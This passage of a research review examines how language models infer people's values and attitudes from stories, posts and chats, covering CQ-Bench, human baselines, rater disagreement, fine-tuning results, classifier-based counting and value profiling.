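|---|---|
| GPT-4o without adaptation | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The consensus of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| A personalised model | 0.334 |

Before fine-tuning (further training on examples), GPT-4o predicted a person's ratings less well than another person's ratings did. After fine-tuning on 600 posts on which raters had agreed unusually well, it predicted a person's ratings about as well as the average rating from eight or more other people did.

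The personalised model combined the fine-tuned model's ratings with a person's answers to 25 calibration questions. Epstein and colleagues chose these questions because they brought out the main differences between raters in a pilot study, in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts. They tested the personalised model on posts it hadn't seen, but not on new people, so it might do less well for someone new who had answered only the 25 questions.

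### Why the correlations look so low

When most ratings are zero, rank correlation can be low even if raters agree on most of them, so the correlation of 0.201 between people may understate their agreement. Suppose two raters each see one faint value in a post, rate it 1, and rate the other 18 values 0. If they choose different values, they still agree on 17 of the 19 ratings, but their correlation is about −0.06. If neither sees any value, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, and the study leaves such pairs out. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the correlations to compare people with models, and warn against reading them as absolute levels of agreement.

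The rating procedure may also have lowered agreement. To save time, raters started with broad groups of values and opened only the groups they thought a post expressed. Someone who decided that a post had nothing to do with concern for others would therefore give a zero to every value in that group, even if she might have rated some of them higher one at a time.

Agreement looks better when measured by average error. On a scale of 0 to 6, a person's rating differed from the average of the other raters by 1.11 points on average, and the fine-tuned model's rating differed from the consensus by 0.76. But this measure makes raters look too accurate on values that rarely appear. People had their smallest error, 0.41, on personal security. The average rating for that value was only 0.63 even among posts that GPT-4o had selected as expressing it, so a rater who always answered 0 would seldom be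 far off. People's largest errors were on caring and humility, at about 1.6 points each.

Some of the disagreement came from the raters themselves. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, people who held the value more strongly also saw it more strongly in posts. Chance alone would produce about one such result in nineteen. Republicans were more likely than others to see six of the values, including humility and hedonism. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. Another possible reason is that some people choose high numbers on every scale, but the analysis accounted for all of a person's values at once, which should have removed part of that effect.

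If people do project their values, the choice of readers affects the baseline even when all of them read carefully. A panel of ambitious people would find more ambition in the same posts, and a model judged against them would seem to miss some of it.

### Disagreement as error and as information

When readers give different answers, researchers usually treat the differences as errors and take the majority or average answer. Others, who call their approach perspectivism, treat the differences as information about how different people understand a text.

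One reason to treat disagreement between readers as error is that readers make mistakes. They skim, forget who said what or misunderstand the definitions. Calderon and colleagues list untrained workers and unclear guidelines among the causes of high disagreement. A test also needs answers that can be wrong. Someone who thinks Marta admires her brother for quitting his job has misread the lunch scene, and if we counted that as a perspective, no model could fail the test. Omar and colleagues also note that most people who collect labels want to train or grade a model, which requires one target for each text.

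In the social media study, people agreed more with the consensus than with another individual. Supporters of this view could cite that result, but it fits both views because averaging would smooth out real differences in outlook as well as mistakes.

The personalised model is better evidence for perspectivism. Using someone's answers to 25 questions helped to predict how she would rate other posts, raising the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334. The answers wouldn't have helped if people disagreed only because they were careless.

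The raters' explanations also suggest this. One post warned that a solar storm was about to reach the Earth. One rater saw the post as considerate because it told others about an important event, while another thought of the northern lights and saw humility before nature. In a post about an American football player who thanked his primary school teacher, one rater saw gratitude and loyalty and another saw success. Probably no guideline could show that any of these readings is mistaken.

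Taking the majority answer can also hide a minority completely. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test for replacing a human annotator, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. They suggest testing a model against each group separately. When group membership is unknown, researchers can use a stricter version of the test, which also fails models that make the answers more uniform than people's.

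The two views can be reconciled. Fine-tuning on the consensus raised the correlation by 0.129, and personalisation added another 0.040. Part of the first gain may come from learning how people use the rating scale, but the raters seem to have shared a good deal and differed in partly predictable ways. In attitude detection, where each story has an intended attitude and only a few possible answers, most disagreement is probably error by the reader or the story writer. When people name the broad values in a real post, more of the disagreement is likely to be informative.

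Test builders can investigate why readers disagree by giving some of them the same texts again a few weeks later. Readers who change their answers were probably unsure or inattentive. Those who give the same answer twice but differ from other readers probably understand the text differently.

### Running a human baseline

The first decision is which population the readers should represent. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits a general claim about people, but an internally consistent panel can still be the wrong one. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared a model that graded summaries with two panels of human annotators. Both panels were reliable (0.79 and 0.83), yet the model's grades looked well validated against one panel and unrelated to the other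 panel's grades. This result comes from only one dataset, but it is a good reason to recruit readers from two sources and report their results separately.

Which cultures the readers should come from depends on the text. For real conversations, some readers should come from the same place as the speakers, since they are most likely to catch the hints. A second group of outsiders would make sense for a test of cultural intelligence, which is supposed to be the ability to understand cultures other than one's own. CQ-Bench's characters belong to no particular culture, so readers can't be matched to them, but fluent readers from several countries would at least show whether background affects the scores.

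A human baseline for a multilingual test needs enough readers of each language. For *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026), researchers recruited 480 native speakers, 40 per language. They replaced 39 people who left answers incomplete, failed attention checks, or responded implausibly fast or slowly, to keep the groups equal.

People and models should get the same definitions, examples and answer options. People also need to practise the format on texts that aren't in the test. Testing conditions can change the result considerably. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about images. When people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, 13 of 20 models outscored them, but only six did when people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On one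 set of images, the conditions changed human accuracy by 24 percentage points.

With stories, too, a reader who sees the statement about work before the lunch scene knows what to look for, while one who sees it afterwards has to rely on memory. Since a model can refer back to the whole text, it is fairest to show people the story and the question together, with no time limit.

The number of readers each story needs depends on the purpose. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between a model that answered as people did and one with 30% of its answers scrambled. For accuracy against the majority on a set of social media comments, the design that needed the fewest ratings in total used many comments with one rater each. Measures that compared the full spread of answers often needed dozens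 of raters per item.

Pandita and colleagues also found that researchers become overconfident if they ignore that the same person rates many items. On the same comments, accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. They advise builders to consider using more than the usual three to five raters per item.

For CQ-Bench, 240 people could each read ten of 240 stories, with ten people reading each story. That would cover about 800 attitude questions, enough to detect a gap of 0.05 between people and models if both struggled with many of the same stories. Differences between readers would add only about 0.02 to the margin around their average score, even if they varied as widely as the original three seem to have. If each person took an hour and earned the $15 an hour that Epstein and colleagues paid, wages would total $3,600.

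Researchers commonly split a test among participants. For *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a test of implied meaning in Slovene, volunteers answered 50 questions each, so every question got at least six answers. People averaged about 0.85 overall but scored as low as 0.67 on remarks whose meaning depended on how they were said, a weakness that the overall average alone would have hidden.

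Many published baselines leave out the details that readers need to interpret them. When Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced tests on images, about half had no human score, and another 28% had one without the number of participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks for the number of participants, their results, the conditions and any differences from the model's test. A report on a story test should also include:

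- how the researchers recruited readers, which languages they speak and where they grew up
- the training they received and the reasons for excluding anyone
- whether they saw the question before, with or after the story
- the number of readers per story, and of stories per reader
- each reader's score, with an identifier that reveals nothing else about the person
- agreement between readers, and the name of the statistic
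- the models' scores on the same stories, with a margin of error for the difference

If a human baseline isn't feasible, *STREAM* calls for an explanation and another point of reference. CQ-Bench's value extraction task has no human score, but a small baseline would be easy to collect. A few people could list ten values for each of 25 stories, and GPT-4o could grade their lists alongside the models' lists, with the sources hidden.

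## What prompting, context and fine-tuning change

Liu and colleagues tried to raise scores on CQ-Bench by giving models more detailed instructions. For attitude detection, they told the model to copy out the speech related to the statement and analyse the speakers' attitude before choosing an answer. For the lunch scene, the model would first quote "He's forty-one" and Daniel's remarks about his father, then consider what they imply about a duty to work.

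With the longer prompt for value selection, the model first lists the topics that the story shares with the options, along with the speech on each topic. It then notes which options might fit, compares the ones it is unsure about, and copies out the required number of options in full.

With the longer prompt, the small model Qwen 7B rose from 0.529 to 0.620 in attitude detection but fell from 0.515 to 0.374 in value selection. Most of the larger models handled the extra steps in value selection, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 32B scored higher with them.

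Long instructions probably hurt small models because every step is another chance to make a mistake. A model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so misidentifying a topic at the start affects everything that follows. The model also has to produce the answer in a format specified hundreds of words earlier. If a model carries out each step correctly 90% of the time, it will complete three steps without a mistake 73% of the time, but eight steps only 43% of the time.

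Liu and colleagues also tested small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. These models followed the value selection prompt somewhat better than Qwen 7B did, but they scored lower than small models that answered directly.

Liu and colleagues then added a worked example to the prompt, using only one because each example includes a whole story. The example helped small models follow the instructions and raised some scores, but it didn't necessarily improve their reasoning. On the religious stories, Qwen 7B got worse at attitude detection.

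### Training small models on a larger model's reasoning

Fine-tuning worked better. Liu and colleagues had o3-mini generate reasoning for 500 examples from the main set of stories, then trained four small models to reproduce it. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves a model's original weights unchanged. Training took five passes through the examples and two to three hours on one graphics card. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on the political, social, religious and ethical stories, which include statements the models hadn't seen in training.

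Scores rose on three of the four topics and dropped slightly on the ethical stories. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the four models, improved most, by more than 10%. It scored slightly higher than o3-mini, its teacher model, in attitude detection on political and religious stories. Qwen 14B scored higher than o3-mini in value selection on the same two topics. Attitude detection had only about 300 political questions, so chance could easily produce a small lead. The student models had also been trained on this kind of story, while o3-mini had not.

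Liu and colleagues read 50 samples of the models' reasoning by hand, after finding that GPT-4o couldn't reliably spot the flaws. They found that fine-tuning mainly reduced three kinds of error:

- The answer didn't match the reasoning. One model mentioned alcohol several times while reasoning, then left out the values about alcohol.
- The reasoning linked unrelated ideas. One model took Oliver's preference for a traditional family as evidence of a neutral attitude to giving citizens priority over immigrants for jobs.
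- The model missed a detail. In the story with Harold, a model chose the statement about hunting before fine-tuning and the correct one, about zoos and circuses, afterwards.

### What the improvement shows

The fine-tuned models may have become better at reading values, better at giving valid answers, or more familiar with how GPT-4o-mini writes.

In Harold's case, the models seem to have become better at reading. They can't simply have memorised which attitude goes with which statement, because Liu and colleagues assigned attitudes at random and tested the models on new statements.

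But part of the gain probably came from the model giving valid answers more often. Llama 3.2 3B had scored well below chance in value selection when it reasoned first, so it could have improved a lot just by learning to copy options correctly.

There is also evidence that training can improve the form of a model's answers without improving their content. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers to the World Values Survey and tested whether the models could identify offensive texts. For one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of invalid answers fell from 21.2% to 10.8%, but average F1 also fell, from 30.0% to 28.0%.

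Familiarity with the writer is harder to rule out because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test stories. Its characters may hint at their views on religion in the same ways they hint at their views on work.

A better experiment would restrict every model to valid answers and add a control model. Researchers would train the control on the same 500 stories, with equally long reasoning, but ask it about plain facts, such as who ordered the soup. They would then test all the models on new stories by GPT-4o-mini and on stories written by people. These invented results show how to interpret such an experiment:

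| Model | Stories by GPT-4o-mini | Stories by people |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering freely | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Untrained, restricted to valid answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained on factual questions, restricted | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Trained on values, restricted | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The total gain on stories written by GPT-4o-mini is 26 points. Ten of these points come simply from producing valid answers. Another six come from familiarity with GPT-4o-mini's writing, since the control model gains nothing on stories written by people. The last ten come from training on values, and this part of the gain remains on stories written by people.

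### More text, larger models and explanations of values

In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested several other remedies on English translations of the news articles and manifestos from ValueEval'24, changing one thing at a time. They gave models a sentence alone, the sentence with up to two neighbours on each side, or as much of the document as fitted. They also wrote 58 short passages that define Schwartz's nineteen values, advise annotators and contrast similar values. In half of the conditions, a program added to the input the two passages closest to it in meaning.

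Yeste and Rosso trained the two DeBERTa models on labelled sentences. The other three are general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, which got definitions of the values but no training or examples. The scores are macro-F1:

| Model | Sentence | Document | Sentence and passages | Document and passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 0.260 | 0.285 | 0.273 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.258 | 0.294 |
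| Gemma 12B | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.219 | 0.202 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.215 | 0.171 | 0.241 | 0.194 |
| Mistral 123B | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.220 |

Providing the whole document as context helped the trained models but not the untrained ones. This may be because training can teach a model which parts of a document matter, while an untrained model may label the sentence with values from the surrounding text. Extra context didn't always help trained models either. DeBERTa large's score fell from 0.242 to 0.207 when it was given only the neighbouring sentences as context.

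The passages helped every model, but never by more than 0.03. To test whether relevance mattered, Yeste and Rosso replaced them with random ones. Gemma gained almost nothing from random passages, but relevant ones raised its score by a further 0.013 to 0.024. DeBERTa base, reading whole documents, scored 0.285 without passages, 0.311 with random ones and 0.314 with relevant ones. DeBERTa seems to have learned the definitions by seeing the same 58 passages repeatedly during training, so it made little difference which two it saw with a particular sentence.

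Relevant passages can also introduce errors. In one article, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. Given only this sentence, DeBERTa base labelled it as caring. With the document and two passages on societal security, it correctly chose societal security. In the same article, a commissioner admits that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The model correctly labelled this as conformity to rules without the passages, but wrongly added societal security with them. Among sentences whose labels changed when the passages were added, 23% became entirely correct and 20% stopped being correct. Most of the rest were wrong both times.

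Training mattered more than size. DeBERTa base, with 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), outscored Mistral, with 123 billion. But only the DeBERTa models had been trained on this corpus and its annotators' habits, so the result doesn't show that small models are better at recognising values. Examples in the prompt might have helped the larger models considerably, and today's leading models might do better even without them.

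Information about the reader can also help, as it did with the personalised model of social media posts. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) showed a model how a person had annotated ten texts for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic. This raised the model's average F1 from 0.217 to about 0.35 when predicting which values that person saw in a text, but the study had only five annotators and 50 texts.

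### Using the structure of Schwartz's theory

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, found that filtering sentences by Schwartz's broader groups of values doesn't reliably help and sometimes makes the results significantly worse. With this method, a model first decides whether a sentence expresses any value in a group, such as conservation, and considers the specific values in that group, such as tradition or security, only if the answer is yes.

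The group filter can remove false alarms, but it may also discard values the model identified correctly, and it can't recover those the model missed. If a model finds 60% of the sentences that express tradition and the filter lets through 80% of those, the combined system finds only 48% (0.60 × 0.80).

A filter can also appear to help when the score counts only the sentences that pass it. Yeste and Rosso used a filter to remove sentences that expressed no values before a model detected two broad groups of values, growth and self-protection. On the development data, macro-F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when they counted only the sentences that passed the filter. On the full test set, it was 0.58 with or without the filter.

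Simpler changes improved scores more. A model gives each value a probability, and researchers set the threshold above which the value counts as present. Adjusting these thresholds often helped, but not always. Yeste and Rosso credit the adjustment with raising the score from 0.41 to 0.57 on telling social concerns from personal ones. However, their plain model rose only to 0.43, and the models that reached 0.57 also used word lists or a program that recognises names. For another pair of groups, openness to change and conservation, the adjustment lowered the plain model's score from 0.42 to 0.38.

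Averaging the predictions of several trained models was more dependable. It raised macro-F1 on the self-protection values from 0.321 to 0.342. Adding a general-purpose language model, which was weaker alone but made different mistakes, raised it to 0.353.

Yeste and Rosso got mixed results when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on the labelled sentences with a version of LoRA. Its score rose from 0.230 with prompting to 0.258 with fine-tuning on the conservation values, but fell from 0.191 to 0.132 on the growth values. CQ-Bench's more consistent gains may therefore depend on its format, or on training with o3-mini's reasoning instead of labels alone.

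The order of the values around the circle contains information that the groups leave out. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, first used this order in training, by penalising a model more for predicting values far from the correct one. Any benefit was small, and no greater than when the values were in random order. They then adjusted the trained model's final answers, favouring combinations of neighbouring values and discouraging opposites. This changed the answers for about 2.5% of sentences and made them fit the theory better, while using a random order did not improve the fit. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.293 to 0.294, and they had chosen the settings to avoid lowering it.

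Explaining the circle in a prompt didn't help either. Qwen 72B assigned more labels per sentence, 1.50 instead of 1.07, but its macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.243 to 0.240. Fewer than 0.2% of its answers were invalid, so formatting errors can't explain its low score.

### Training on surveys and stories

Some researchers train models on survey answers so that the models will judge as people in a particular culture would, which is a different aim from recognising what a character thinks. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained ten versions of each of three models, each version on survey answers from a different culture, such as Korean or Turkish. They then tested how well every version identified offensive texts from all ten cultures.

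If the training taught a model about Korea, the Korean version should do best on Korean texts. Adilazuarda and colleagues therefore divided each version's score on its own culture by the best score that any version achieved on that culture, and averaged the ten results. A score of 1 means that no version did better on another culture's texts than the version trained for it. They repeated the test after adding Wikipedia articles about each culture, NormAd's short stories about social norms, or both:

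| Training material | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone can flatten the differences between cultures and that narratives consistently help preserve them. The table supports only part of this. Adding NormAd raised the score for all three models, but adding Wikipedia lowered it for two, and using all three sources never scored higher than using the survey alone. NormAd may help more because its stories show how people behave in particular situations. Adding NormAd also raised Llama's F1 on offensive texts by about 11 points, but the other two models' scores hardly changed.

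A high score on this measure doesn't show that the ten versions of a model differ. If they all gave identical answers, each would match the best score on its own culture, and the result would be a perfect 1. Qwen's 0.92 might therefore mean only that training barely changed it. A low score does show that training didn't make each version best at its own culture.

After training on NormAd's narratives alone, Gemma scored 8.1% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 45.3% after training on the survey. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so Gemma had probably stopped answering in the required form. Adilazuarda and colleagues also suspect it had become worse at following instructions.

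*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on conversations that models generated by role-playing social scenes adapted to different cultures. The fine-tuning brought the models' values closer to those in the World Values Survey. The conversations resemble CQ-Bench's stories, so researchers could use CQ-Bench to check whether the same training also makes models better at recognising values.

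## From test scores to practical use

The values in CQ-Bench stories are already listed in an answer key, but in practice people want models to recognise values for other purposes. A political scientist may want to count how often parties appeal to tradition. An app may use a person's messages to describe their values, and a chatbot may have to adapt its answer to the person asking. A good recognition score is some evidence that a model could do these things, but each task can go wrong in ways that the score doesn't measure.

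### Counting values in a collection of texts

To count the values in a text, a researcher runs a classifier over every sentence and adds up the labels. Mistakes on single sentences do little harm if they cancel out. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso tested whether they do. They used the ValueEval'24 competition's 14,569 expert-labeled test sentences, taken from news articles and manifestos. On English text, their classifier, built from several trained DeBERTa models, was about as good as the competition's best systems.

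Yeste and Rosso compared three ways of setting the probability threshold above which a value counts as present:

| Threshold | Macro-F1 | Value mentions found, compared with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| The default of 0.5 | 0.284 | 39% too few |
| Tuned for the best macro-F1 | 0.335 | 28% too many |
| Set so that each value is as frequent as in an annotated sample | 0.336 | Within 1% |

The last two thresholds have nearly the same macro-F1, yet one gives a good total and the other a bad one, so a benchmark that ranks systems by macro-F1 would rate them about equally.

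Tuning for F1 inflates the count because F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving a sentence unlabelled. Suppose 100 sentences in a collection express tradition. F1 equals twice the number of correct labels, divided by the number of labels plus the number of sentences that really express the value:

| Threshold | Sentences labelled | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 25 | 50 / 140 ≈ 0.36 |
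| Generous | 120 | 41 | 82 / 220 ≈ 0.37 |

The generous threshold adds 80 sentences, of which only 16 express tradition. F1 still rises slightly, but the number of sentences labeled as tradition goes from far too low to too high. In Yeste and Rosso's data, too, only about one in five sentences with probabilities near the tuned threshold expressed the value.

The third threshold needs only a small annotated sample. With 50 annotated documents, the total was typically within about 4%, but the collection closely resembled the sample, which made the estimate easier. Assuming that each value was as common as in the sample, without using a classifier, was nearly as accurate (an average error of 0.27 percentage points per value, against 0.21 with the classifier). A classifier is most useful when the new texts differ from the sample, but its totals can also be less accurate then. For texts from a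 single language, the classifier's total was off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%.

### Comparing groups of texts

Researchers usually want to compare groups, such as manifestos with news. Suppose 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences express a value. A classifier finds half of the true cases in both groups and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences:

- manifestos: 0.50 × 14% + 0.05 × 86% = 11.3%
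- news: 0.50 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 7.7%

The true difference is 8 points, but the classifier reports 3.6, because its mistakes narrow the gap just as a model judge's do. In general,

measured difference = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true difference

where the true positive rate is the classifier's recall, and the false positive rate is the share of other sentences that it wrongly flags. In the example, the difference shrinks to (0.50 − 0.05) × 8 = 3.6 points.

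Dividing by 0.45 undoes the shrinkage only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, and Yeste and Rosso's classifier did not. For concern for all people, one of the three kinds of universalism, it found 55% of the true cases in manifestos and 41% in news. It also wrongly flagged 8.1% of the other manifesto sentences and 2.8% of the other news sentences. At those rates, the invented shares of 14% and 6% would be measured as 14.7% and 5.1%, so the difference would look slightly too large before any correction (9.6 points instead of 8). When Yeste and Rosso applied the standard correction to their real data, a true difference of 10.2 points became 30.4.

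Without that correction, and with thresholds matched to the annotated sample, their classifier compared manifestos with news fairly well. It detected seven of the nine statistically significant differences and got their sizes about right. But this was because two errors happened to offset each other, which they may not do in another collection. The test set also had only 56 manifestos.

The classifier understated differences between languages. A 10-point difference came out as about 6 points on average, and the classifier detected only 49% of the 126 differences that were significant in the experts' labels. Someone using it to compare Hebrew and French news would conclude that the two were more alike than they are. Some of the differences in the experts' labels may come from the habits of each language's annotators rather than the texts.

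The best remedy was to measure the classifier's error separately in each group and correct for it. If experts find a value in 12% of the sentences in a group's annotated documents and the classifier reports 8%, the researcher adds 4 percentage points to the classifier's figure for the rest of that group's documents. With about 58 annotated documents per language, the better versions of this method detected 86% of the significant differences. With about 22, the method detected 60%, compared with 51% for uncorrected counts, and with about six it was worse than not correcting. The method therefore starts to help at roughly 20 annotated documents per group.

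Yeste and Rosso also counted values using labels from Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose model. When they prompted it with examples, it found 61% or 86% too many value mentions, depending on whether a separate step first checked that a sentence expressed any value. After fine-tuning, it found 54% too few. One prompted version found stimulation more often in news sentences (4.9%) than in manifesto sentences (1.7%), but in the experts' labels stimulation was 4.8 points more common in manifestos. Gemma-2-9B is a small model from 2024, so today's leading models may count much better. Researchers can't assume this from a high benchmark score, but they need only an annotated sample to check.

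On CQ-Bench's social stories, o3-mini often assigned a side to characters who were supposed to have none. If a model made the same error when counting attitudes in letters to a newspaper, it would make the public seem more opinionated than it is, even if it rarely mistook support for opposition.

### Describing one person's values

When a model describes one person, it has far fewer texts to work from, so its mistakes are less likely to cancel out. CQ-Bench also tests only whether a model can identify the values a text expresses. A description of someone's values is supposed to cover things she hasn't mentioned, so a model could interpret every message correctly and still describe her badly.

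It also isn't obvious what to compare the description with. *Value Portrait* (2025), which develops a values test for language models, discusses problems with the two usual choices, self-reports and annotators' judgments. People filling in a questionnaire may lack insight into their own values, and annotators who infer values from someone's words may rely on stereotypes. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard instrument based on Schwartz's theory, reduces the first problem by asking people how similar they are to someone described in concrete terms. *Value Portrait* treats such self-reports as imperfect but among the most practical measures available.

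Researchers used a version of this questionnaire to test whether a model could work out people's values from casual conversation. They had 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, text a chatbot that played a friend called Day. The participants sent an average of 159 messages over about three and a half weeks. The chatbot's instructions never mentioned values. The participants also filled in the 57-item questionnaire, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then predicted each person's answers using only the chats.

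On a scale of 1 to 6, Gemini exactly matched the participant's answer on 30.1% of the items and came within one point on 63.6%. Random answers would produce an exact match 17% of the time. The 63.6% figure is harder to interpret, because a program that always answered 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5. Across the nineteen values, the rank correlation between Gemini's scores and the participants' own was about 0.58, a moderate match. Gemini did best on humility and achievement. Its agreement with the participants was barely better than chance on societal security and face (keeping up one's public image).

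The researchers also showed each participant two charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from Gemini, without revealing which was which. Fifteen preferred the questionnaire's chart and five preferred Gemini's. One of the five realised she had misread several questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale, and that she might answer more decisively, as Gemini had, if she took the questionnaire again.

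Other participants rejected Gemini's answers because they rested on flimsy evidence. One had rated the importance of being wealthy 5 out of 6, but Gemini gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. Another had rated the importance of never being shamed 3, but Gemini gave it 6 because she had described herself as permanently embarrassed. Her embarrassment was private and didn't reflect concern for her public image.

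The most troubling mistake involved a subject that never came up. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. Gemini gave it 2, explaining in his voice that he didn't really think about it. After reading this, he seemed to agree. He may have learned something about himself, but he may also have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. So a person's agreement after reading the model's reasoning is weak evidence that the model was right. It would be better to record people's views first, as the questionnaire did, and give those more weight.

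Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) dealt with both problems in *Value Faces*. Their system reads a person's existing chats with friends, relatives and colleagues, and makes a separate profile of the values that person expresses in each relationship. A model rates how strongly the person expresses each of Schwartz's ten values in a conversation, from 1 to 5, or returns "no data". In early tests without that option, models gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed. A person who never mentioned national security, for example, could be rated as not caring about it.

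Eighteen people contributed 79 chat logs. Koo and colleagues tested whether the profiles could help identify which relationship a new conversation came from, and found that they doubled the odds of a correct guess. For someone with four chats, a guess would be right 40% of the time instead of 25%. Before seeing any results, the participants had also written down how they thought their values differed between relationships. The differences the system found matched theirs more often than expected by chance (an odds ratio of 1.78). Both results suggest that the profiles contain real information, but far too little to rely on a single profile.

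They also make it harder to justify a general description of someone's values. A woman may defend her own judgement to a colleague but defer to her mother on the same question. A model that had seen only the messages to her mother might correctly report conformity in every one and still be wrong about how she behaves at work. Koo and colleagues don't treat any one profile as the authentic one. Conversations with a chatbot also show how someone behaves in only one relationship, and probably an unusual one.

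Even if such profiles were accurate, that wouldn't settle whether anyone should make them. Of the 20 people who chatted with Day, 17 worried about companies using the technology to profile people's values. Participants also told Day about relatives and roommates who had never agreed to take part.

### Acting on what a model has recognised

A chatbot may understand its user correctly and still give an answthat ignores what it understood. Miao and colleagues studied this gap using measurement units, for which they could define a correct answer. In one of their conversations, a customer asks for help with a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius. He gives his name as Antoine and a phone number in the French format, then asks for the temperature, which a helpful assistant would give in Celsius.

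Miao and colleagues wrote 4,992 conversations of this kind, each with a picture, covering ten countries. They kept the wording fixed and changed only the cues, so that Antoine became James or Zhang Wei. Some versions had no cues, others had one or two, and in the most explicit version the user named his country. In two separate tasks, the models had to say where the user came from and answer his question about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price.

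With one cue, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they were nearly perfect. They were worse at choosing the right units, even though the instructions told them to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background. They did much better when told to identify that background first and then use it in the answer. So they had the relevant knowledge, but often didn't use it unless the instructions laid out the steps.

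The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Miao and colleagues counted how often a model explicitly used the user's country to choose its answer. For a small version of Google's Gemma 4, the share rose from 16% with ordinary reasoning to 37% with the extra instructions. The largest Gemma and Qwen models they tested reached 93% and 97% with those instructions. Their program looked for linking words such as "so" and "therefore", and a manual check showed that it missed some implicit links.

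People who had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past 15 years also answered some of the questions as if they were the chatbot. They used suitable units in 91.2% of conversations set in that country and in 75.0% of the American conversations mixed in as a control. These results confirm that an attentive reader can use the cues, but they aren't a fair human baseline because Miao and colleagues had first removed annotators who didn't follow the task or got most of their answers wrong. This eliminated about a third of the answers.

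A model can give the right answer without adapting to its user. A chatbot that always used metric units would be right for about 87% of the combinations of country and measurement, excluding prices, because eight of the ten countries use metric units for everything. Prices are a better test because nearly every country has its own currency, and the models tended to default to dollars. Miao and colleagues also translated the price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese, which made the country easy to identify from the language alone. One model still quoted dollars in 29% of cases without other cues and in 5% of cases with two other cues.

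### How far units can stand for values

The experiment shows that a model's ability to recognise something can differ from its ability to apply it, even in an easy case. It doesn't measure how large the gap would be for values, and there are reasons to expect the size to be different.

Nearly everyone who lives in a country uses its units, but its typical values are not shared as widely. Inferring from Antoine's phone number that he wants Celsius is helpful, but inferring his views on religion from it is stereotyping. The instructions that helped with units could therefore do harm with values if they encouraged a model to guess a person's country from his name and then his opinions from his country. If the person has said anything about the subject, the model should use that.

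What it means to apply a value is also less clear than how to choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose Marta, who disapproves of her brother's early retirement, asks a chatbot to write his birthday card. The chatbot could tease him about fishing all day, leave the subject out or suggest that she be kind about it. It could understand her perfectly and still give any of these replies. The best one depends on what she wants from the card, and perhaps on what she owes her brother.

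Miao and colleagues tested models on words whose meaning varies between cultures, such as whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening", and whether a basket holds "some" eggs or "half". These questions have no correct answer, so the researchers measured only how often cues changed a model's choice. In three models, the full set of cues changed between 3% and 9% of answers on average. When one cue suggested the user's country, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed "evening" to "night" on some clock pictures for nine of the ten countries. It reacted to the presence of a cue more than to the culture behind it. Counting every change as adaptation would therefore overstate how well the model adapts to culture.

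Some requests involving values have fairly clear answers, and researchers could build a test from them. For example, a man might mention in passing that he never prays, then later ask for a reading for his father's funeral and add that his father felt the same way, which would make a psalm a poor suggestion. In half of the conversations, his name and phone number could point to a very religious country, to check whether the model follows what he said or what people there usually believe. The researchers would also ask the model separately whether the man is religious. If it answered correctly but still suggested a psalm, it would have recognised his views and failed to apply them.

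### Matching the evidence to the use

The evidence that a recognition test provides is enough for only the first use in this table:

| Use | Evidence to ask for | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing how well models infer attitudes from stories | Scores on the same checked stories, with margins of error and a human baseline | A ranking based on small gaps |
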